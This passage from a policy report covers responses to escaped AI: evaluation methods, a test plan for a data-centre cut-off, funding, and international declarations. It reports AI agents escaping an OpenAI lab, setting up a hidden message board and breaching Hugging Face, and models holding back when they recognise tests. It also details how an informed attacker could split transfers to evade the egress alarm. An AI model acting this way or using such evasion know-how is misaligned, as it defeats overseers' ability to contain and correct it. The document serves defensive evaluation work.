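| Countermeasure that stops half | 50% | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Defensive AIs that stop a quarter, with a leak | 60% | 90% | 37.5% | 20% |

In the last row, the leak cancels the whole benefit. The figures are invented, but they show why an evaluation of Bengio's plan for defensive AIs would have to cover the laboratories' security as well as the AIs' ability to fight.

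The chain also allows countermeasures to be compared with prevention. Bengio notes that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. A countermeasure would have to raise P(D) from 50% to about 99.9% to match that.

Bengio recommends calculating the product for each set of estimates and then averaging the results. Averaging the estimates first can give a different answer. Suppose two experts both put the chance of B or C at 80%. One puts A and the failure of defences at 90% each, and the other puts them at 10% each. Their products are about 65% and 1%, which average 33%. Averaging their estimates for each question before multiplying would give 20%.

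The chain covers only whether a catastrophe happens, not how severe it is, so it leaves out the benefit of measures that would make one smaller, such as backup power for hospitals. P(D) is probably its least reliable estimate, because little is known about how well defences work. Bengio calls for a major research effort to reduce that uncertainty.

### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials or experts talk through their decisions in a scripted crisis. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

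In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

Of the 50 people who took part in the four runs, only 17 were current or former US government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the last run, so the first three mostly show how researchers think officials should respond.

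The clearest finding was that the response participants wanted depended on who they thought was responsible. Participants who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to mobilise to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The US could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help.

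Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they were uncertain about further attacks, they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

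The participants also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first, but had only the government's general list of critical sectors. They didn't know whether the government could shut down particular machines, or what else would fail if it did. They asked for a response plan, quick analysis of AI models, trusted communications, backup systems and a private channel to China. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

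An exercise like this is useful for exposing missing plans and unclear authority, but it can't show whether a shutdown would work, because the AI followed a script and didn't react to the officials' choices. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but that was because the AI in the script had already spread so far.

RAND plans to run the scenario again and may give participants a capability they lacked, such as rapid attribution. Comparing their decisions with those of earlier groups would come closer to measuring the capability's value, but would take many runs. Suppose three of four groups chose well with the capability and one of four did without it. If the capability made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 24% of the time.

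European officials ran into a similar problem with definitions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit a fictional government-funded AI model. A competitor then releases a similarly capable model with public weights and few safeguards.

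Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The scenario is about misuse, but responders to a rogue AI would also need agreed thresholds and independent assessments. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies hold their own worst-case exercises.

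### Drills, cyber ranges and isolated testbeds

In a live drill, people carry out the response instead of talking about it. They phone the on-call engineer, disconnect the machines and restore the service from backups. In November 2018, for instance, DARPA and the US Department of Energy had crews restart a blacked-out power grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team of attackers tried to stop them.

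A drill can show that a phone number is out of date or that a backup generator won't start. It also provides real response times, especially if nobody has warned the staff. But organisers have to keep the drill safe, so it will usually understate the harm of a real shutdown.

Cyber ranges are copies of real networks, cut off from the outside, on which teams can attack and defend without hurting anyone. Because a range is easy to reset, it can produce enough trials to estimate how often a defence catches an attack. If a defence succeeds in 30 trials out of 30, its true failure rate could still be about 10%, since a defence that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row (0.9³⁰). Showing with similar confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row.

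The trials also have to differ enough from each other. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) has 400 test cases in contained environments, covering risks such as covert scheming. They are 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, and the variations change only surface details. A defence that stops one variation will probably stop most of the other 19, so 400 successes would be much weaker evidence than 400 successes in unrelated tests.

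Another testbed, from *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), has 20 scenarios set in areas such as finance, cloud recovery and shutting down a model. In each one, an agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that does harm and a fourth that fixes the problem safely. Preview commands don't count as either harm or a fix, so an agent that only looks around isn't scored as having acted.

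Both testbeds measure whether AI systems misbehave, not how well people stop them. Researchers could adapt them by adding a team of defenders and measuring how long the team takes to stop the misbehaviour. They could also learn from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which judges studies by whether they measure the right thing, cover enough of it, and apply outside the laboratory. It attributes its finding of weak plausibility to immature evaluation methods, not to low risk. Likewise, a lack of good evidence for a countermeasure doesn't prove that it fails.

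### Real incidents and expert judgement

Real incidents include surprises that no test designer would have thought of, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in a software store. But it is hard to tell from them what a different response would have achieved. One way to find out is to run a new monitor on old records, which is presumably how OpenAI worked out when its newer monitoring would have raised the alarm.

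Engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what it has to catch, so success on that attack is weak evidence that the monitor works. A fairer test would use incidents the engineers had not seen and would also count false alarms on ordinary days.

Outside reviewers also need access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR considers necessary, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run every model involved. Outsiders would need OpenAI's help to rerun the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Congress has also had trouble getting records. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI failed to release the logs he had requested.

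When there are no incidents or tests to draw on, researchers can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, and they usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study that RAND ran in early 2025, in which 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

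The experts had little optimism about most categories and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards were the most promising, and mandatory audits and standards were among the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

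The growing scepticism could mean that the experts learned from each other's objections, or that the optimists gave way to the majority. In July 2026, Illinois adopted mandatory audits for large AI developers, so such audits were more feasible than the experts expected, at least in one state. The study is about preventing catastrophes, so it isn't evidence for or against measures such as kill switches.

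Answers from a larger panel are still hard to interpret. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a three-round study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if they were all aspects of one event. Such answers help to rank risks, but are too ambiguous to use as p in the rule for acting.

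### Obstacles to testing

Researchers cannot test a countermeasure against the worst case, because they have no rogue superintelligence to test it on, and disconnecting the world's internet as a trial would cause much of the harm the trial was meant to study. Engineers can instead test the parts, such as one data centre or one region's network. But parts that pass separate tests, and the connections between them, may still fail when a response needs all of them at once. Accidents can provide some of the missing evidence. For example, faults in Northern Virginia showed that data centres switch to backup power.

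The second problem is that models may recognise a test. A model playing the rogue AI might then hold back, which would make the defence look better than it is. Researchers can hide tests among ordinary work, or remove clues from them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* rejects scenarios that contain clues, such as signs that the test intercepted an action.

More realistic tests can be more dangerous, as AISI found when it gave its agents real internet access. Human experts are safer opponents and will try hard even though they know it is a test, but they work more slowly than an AI and can't copy themselves. Researchers could also train a model to attack without holding back, although it might not behave like one that went rogue by itself.

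Published plans may also end up in training data, as Generous and colleagues warn. Some researchers add a unique string of characters to sensitive documents so that developers can filter them out. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if a developer ignores the string or somebody describes the plan elsewhere without it.

A more reliable approach is to test the measure twice, once against an opponent that has read the plan and once against one that has not. The gap between the two results shows how much the measure depends on secrecy. Decoys depend on it heavily, because an attacker that knows which clues to look for can recognise most of them. Defenders can publish the design of such a measure and keep secret only the details they can change, such as where the decoys are, but they then have to keep changing those details.

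### An evaluation plan for a data-centre cut-off

A cut-off that stops a model from copying itself out of a data centre is a good candidate for a full evaluation, because engineers can test it now and reverse it within minutes. Suppose the operator limits a group of AI machines to a total of 100 megabits per second of outgoing traffic. An alarm goes off once the group has sent 50 gigabytes to any new address. Unless an engineer establishes within an hour that the transfer is legitimate, a switch disconnects the group.

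The first 50 gigabytes take 67 minutes, so the switch operates after just over two hours. By then about 95 gigabytes have left, less than a tenth of a one-terabyte model. But a 60-gigabyte model would escape in 80 minutes, so the operator should state in advance that the measure protects only large models.

An outside body should choose the attackers and write down the pass marks before the tests begin, so that nobody can lower them afterwards.

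| Measure | Test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 60 unannounced transfers of dummy data, some at night and at weekends | Disconnection within 130 minutes every time |
| Share caught | 300 attempts to copy a dummy one-terabyte model, using varied methods | No complete copy gets out |
| False alarms | Three months of normal work with the alarm on and the switch off | At most one alarm a day, and engineers correctly clear 95% within the hour |
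| Collateral harm | Disconnection of volunteers' machines | Under $20,000 of lost work each time |
| Informed opponent | Another 300 attempts by human experts and AI agents that have the full plan | No complete copy gets out |
| Danger from the measure | Attempts to use the switch against innocent customers | Service returns within ten minutes |

The informed opponents would probably succeed. If they sent 40 gigabytes to each of 25 new addresses, the whole terabyte would leave in 22 hours without setting off the alarm. The operator could fix this by adding up the traffic to all new addresses. That would cause more false alarms, so the three-month test would have to start again.

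A countermeasure's test result is good enough if an alarm is likely enough to be true to justify acting on it. Suppose an escaped copy of an AI system would do $50 million of damage, disconnecting it would prevent 80% of that damage, and each disconnection costs $20,000. Disconnection is then justified if the alarm has more than a 0.05% chance of being true ($20,000 ÷ $40 million).

Disconnecting at such a low threshold can still be expensive. With one false alarm a day, disconnecting every time would cost $7.3 million a year, which is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an escape attempt is above about 18%. If engineers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and never dismiss a real escape, the yearly cost falls to $365,000 and the break-even chance to about 0.9%. Allowing an hour for checking therefore saves a lot of money, and the traffic limit prevents much of a large model from being copied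 out in that time.

The results would apply only to attackers about as capable as those in the tests. Claude's rapid improvement in Palisade's copying tests suggests the results could soon be out of date. The operator should therefore repeat the tests with informed opponents whenever a much more capable model comes out or engineers change the network.

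## What has been funded, built and tested so far

The data-centre cut-off needs no new science, but a company or government would still have to pay to build and test it. Most of the money that could help against a rogue AI has so far gone towards protecting software and infrastructure from human attackers. Work aimed at rogue AI itself consists mainly of papers, tabletop exercises and changes AI companies have made in their own laboratories.

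### Resilience funds

Some of the largest sums come from OpenAI and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. None of these areas is specifically about finding or removing an escaped AI. The cybersecurity grants may still help, because they are meant for organisations that can't afford AI-based defences, and those organisations would be easy targets for a rogue AI.

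Zaremba gives $25 billion as the total for AI resilience and for life sciences and curing disease in the years ahead, without splitting it between them, although Woollaston reported the full sum as a commitment to "societal resilience". The $130 million, about 0.5% of that total, is therefore a better guide to current resilience funding.

OpenAI itself announced a further $1 billion on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the money covers subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that US operators come first. The help could still be useful to a small water company, for example, but if OpenAI counts the subsidy at list price, the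 programme will cost it less than $1 billion, and some recipients may later become paying customers.

The subsidy makes recipients dependent on OpenAI's models. If a rogue AI turned out to be a copy of one of those models, OpenAI might have to suspend that model while it investigated, and the water company would lose its defences during the emergency. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse a break-in it had suffered. Recipients would be safer with a second model that they could run themselves.

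Government money is easier to trace to particular projects, but the sums are smaller. Britain started AISI's predecessor with £100 million in 2023. It later announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic safety", which includes protecting the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects. In 2025 AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. DARPA's competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws paid $29.5 million in prizes. The EU has set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of private security firms that can help member countries during a major cyberattack. The prizes and the reserve were meant for ordinary cyberattacks, but a hospital infected by a rogue AI could also use the fixes and call the firms.

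### Government exercises and plans

US agencies began rehearsing responses to AI security incidents with AI companies in 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour tabletop exercise that the cybersecurity agency CISA held that June at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from governments and companies took part, including officials from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Palantir. CISA kept the scenario secret, but an official told Axios that it concerned "threats we are seeing now" and how to share information about them. Those threats almost certainly involved people using or attacking AI, because nobody was seeing rogue AI systems in 2024.

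CISA ran another exercise that September and in January 2025 published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. A company that finds an unfamiliar agent on its network could use the contacts in the playbook, though the playbook wouldn't settle who is allowed to shut the agent down.

RAND ran exercises about a rogue AI, but most of the participants were analysts rather than officials. China's emergency plan lists AI security without explaining how to respond. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked agencies to include AI in their incident-response standards and playbooks. Neither plan provides a tested procedure for stopping an AI that has no operator.

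### What AI companies rehearse

According to Curi, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies expect an event large enough to need rehearsing. It would most likely be a cyberattack, and it would cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Their planning is mostly about what happens to the companies after a disaster. Curi reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that planners assume Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI. Executives know that regulation can't pass now but want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

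The companies may hold more technical rehearsals that they don't discuss. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which could include tracing and stopping an agent, but gave no details. Anthropic declined to comment. The public evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the companies are preparing for a political backlash. It doesn't show whether they have practised, for example, helping a cloud company remove an escaped model.

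Political preparation has some value, because laws written in a panic could easily require the wrong kind of kill switch. But the companies would have an interest in laws that spare them liability or expense. Legislators would be better prepared if they had their own technical advice before the emergency.

### OpenAI's changes after July

The changes OpenAI promised after the attack on Hugging Face are much better documented. The company's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the technical report on the incident describe the state of the work in August.

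| Change | Status in August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests that involve tools | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Paging staff about the most severe alerts, and pausing work they can't clear within 30 minutes | In force |
| Stronger isolation of research machines | Under way, with many jobs paused until they comply |
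| Ending tests automatically if nobody answers a page | In development |
| A tool for halting tests across the whole company | In development |
| Rules on what triggers escalation and who decides to pause | Being written |

OpenAI lists the escalation rules under the heading "Changes made", but describes most of them in the future tense. The rules will determine which alerts count as severe. The 30-minute rule would have stopped the test on 27 June only if OpenAI had classed the scanning of its research network as a likely breach of a critical security boundary.

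The rule could also take an hour to trigger a pause, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear it. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's internal credentials with each other 26 minutes after first obtaining them, but didn't run commands on its servers for another 11 hours. A one-hour response would have been too late to stop the sharing but early enough to prevent most of the damage.

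Most of the evidence that OpenAI made these changes comes from OpenAI. The strongest evidence is the added computing cost and the delays to training. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. A company racing its competitors would have little reason to invent such delays. They show that OpenAI slowed down, but not that the new controls would stop the next attack.

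Other evidence is less reassuring. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of a news report. Dividing the duties could work if each group knows what it is responsible for. But unclear responsibility was one of the problems in July, when the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the agents' message board.

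Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. The agents in July reportedly ran by themselves for days. Whoever was right in February, it is hard for outsiders to rely on a safeguard when the company itself interprets the conditions for applying it.

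The assessors that OpenAI admitted in November could check the new controls if these fall within their agreed scopes. A simple test would be to stage a harmless breach at night without warning the staff, then publish how long the staff took to pause the work.

### Declarations and working arrangements

On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but seven weeks later it hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

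Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gives the Canadian government's list, which has only six of those countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and several nonprofits, including Bengio's LawZero. The Canadian government said the call was open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. Neither list includes the US, China, Google or Meta.

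The part on shared alerts is the most relevant to rogue AI. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents, which would help with the problem that RAND and the European exercises both found. But they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", so signing gave companies no new contact for reporting an escaped model.

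The companies also promise to be able to halt any models "within their control", including those still in training or used only by their own staff. That would cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but not a rogue AI running on stolen hardware. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth.

Two more initiatives are at an earlier stage. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants to pursue it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a plan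 that Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) had already outlined after the Paris meeting.

| Initiative | What exists now | What would make it useful in an incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Call | A signed declaration | A contact point staffed day and night, and agreed classes of incident |
| UN framework | A call for countries to write one within a year | Members that include the US and China, and a way to warn each other quickly |
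| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | A duty to disclose incidents within hours |

Existing working arrangements are narrower. The Paris text builds on an international network of government bodies, including AISI, whose members have run joint tests of AI models. National cybersecurity teams already exchange warnings about ordinary attacks, and police forces worked together to dismantle Emotet. Adding AI incidents to those channels would probably be faster than creating a new institution, and could start with willing countries. The hardest gap to fill is the absence of the US and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

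### Whether response is neglected

Gruetzemacher claims that the current literature "focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention". His background survey names ten works on responding to loss of control or limiting what an AI could do, five of them from RAND. It leaves out some others, such as Bengio's proposals and the Los Alamos paper. Even so, the field is small enough that one institution produced half the works on such a list, and it could shrink quickly if RAND's funding or interests changed.

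Measuring how much larger prevention is than response would take comparable counts of papers, staff or spending, which a list of works on response doesn't provide. The result would also depend heavily on how the work was classified. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, prevents an escape if it catches an agent early but is part of the response if it catches one late. Response would look neglected if this monitoring were counted as prevention, and expensive if it were counted as detection. AISI's grants are also hard to classify, because "systemic safety" covers much besides emergencies.

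A critic of Gruetzemacher's claim could reply that the work already exists under other names. Ordinary security tools raised most of the alerts in July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders by the usual methods, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings. Emergency managers already plan for blackouts and hospital closures. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly treats AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries as one of the risks that better cyber defence should address. It describes a limited opportunity to strengthen defences now, before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

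This reply is right about much of the work on detection, hardening and recovery, which helps regardless of where the threat comes from. A patched server is harder to break into whoever is attacking it, and a backup generator keeps a ventilator running whatever caused the blackout. A count of only the papers with "loss of control" in the title would miss nearly all of this work.

Security teams rarely have to ask whether an attacker has a human operator, because so far there has nearly always been one. Their standard remedies after an attack include arrests, sanctions and negotiation, which would do little against a system with no owner. Emergency managers are used to disasters that affect whole regions, but not to ones that adapt to the response. A rogue AI could affect as wide an area as a natural disaster and adapt as a hacker does, and few organisations practise for both at once.

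Capacity is another weakness of the reply. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and if an AI system attacked thousands of organisations, every response firm's clients would need help at the same time. Europe's reserve is more useful when one country needs help than when all of them do.

The claim of neglect therefore seems right about two stages of the work, but not about all of it. Nobody has a reliable way to establish that an AI is acting without human control, or an organised means of finding its copies on machines in many countries. Both problems are small enough for modest grants to make a difference. For example, 5% of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million is $6.5 million, which would pay about 20 researchers $300,000 each to work on them for a year.

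### Progress at each stage

The table separates incidents on a developer's own machines from those in which the AI runs elsewhere, because progress on the two differs so much. "Proposed" means only a plan exists, "funded" means somebody has committed money or staff, and "built" means a system or team is operating. "Tested" means somebody has tried the countermeasure in an exercise, experiment or real incident, whether or not it succeeded.

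| Stage | On the developer's own machines | On other people's machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Built: OpenAI's rule for pausing work, though its wider plan was unfinished in August | Tested: RAND's tabletop exercises, which exposed missing plans |
| Detection | Tested: the alerts of June and July 2026, several of which came late | Tested: decoys, which have recorded a handful of possible AI attackers |
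| Verification | Tested: OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents the day after its last alert | Tested for identifying the model; proposed for telling whether a person controls it |
| Containment | Tested: AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert | Proposed: data-centre cut-offs, chip licences and network shutdowns |
| Neutralisation | Tested: OpenAI took ten days to shut down every version of its model | Proposed: AI that hunts AI; the nearest tests are malware clean-ups |
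| Recovery | Tested: OpenAI rebuilt its package store, and an agent got out again within two days | Tested for blackouts only, in drills for restarting the grid |
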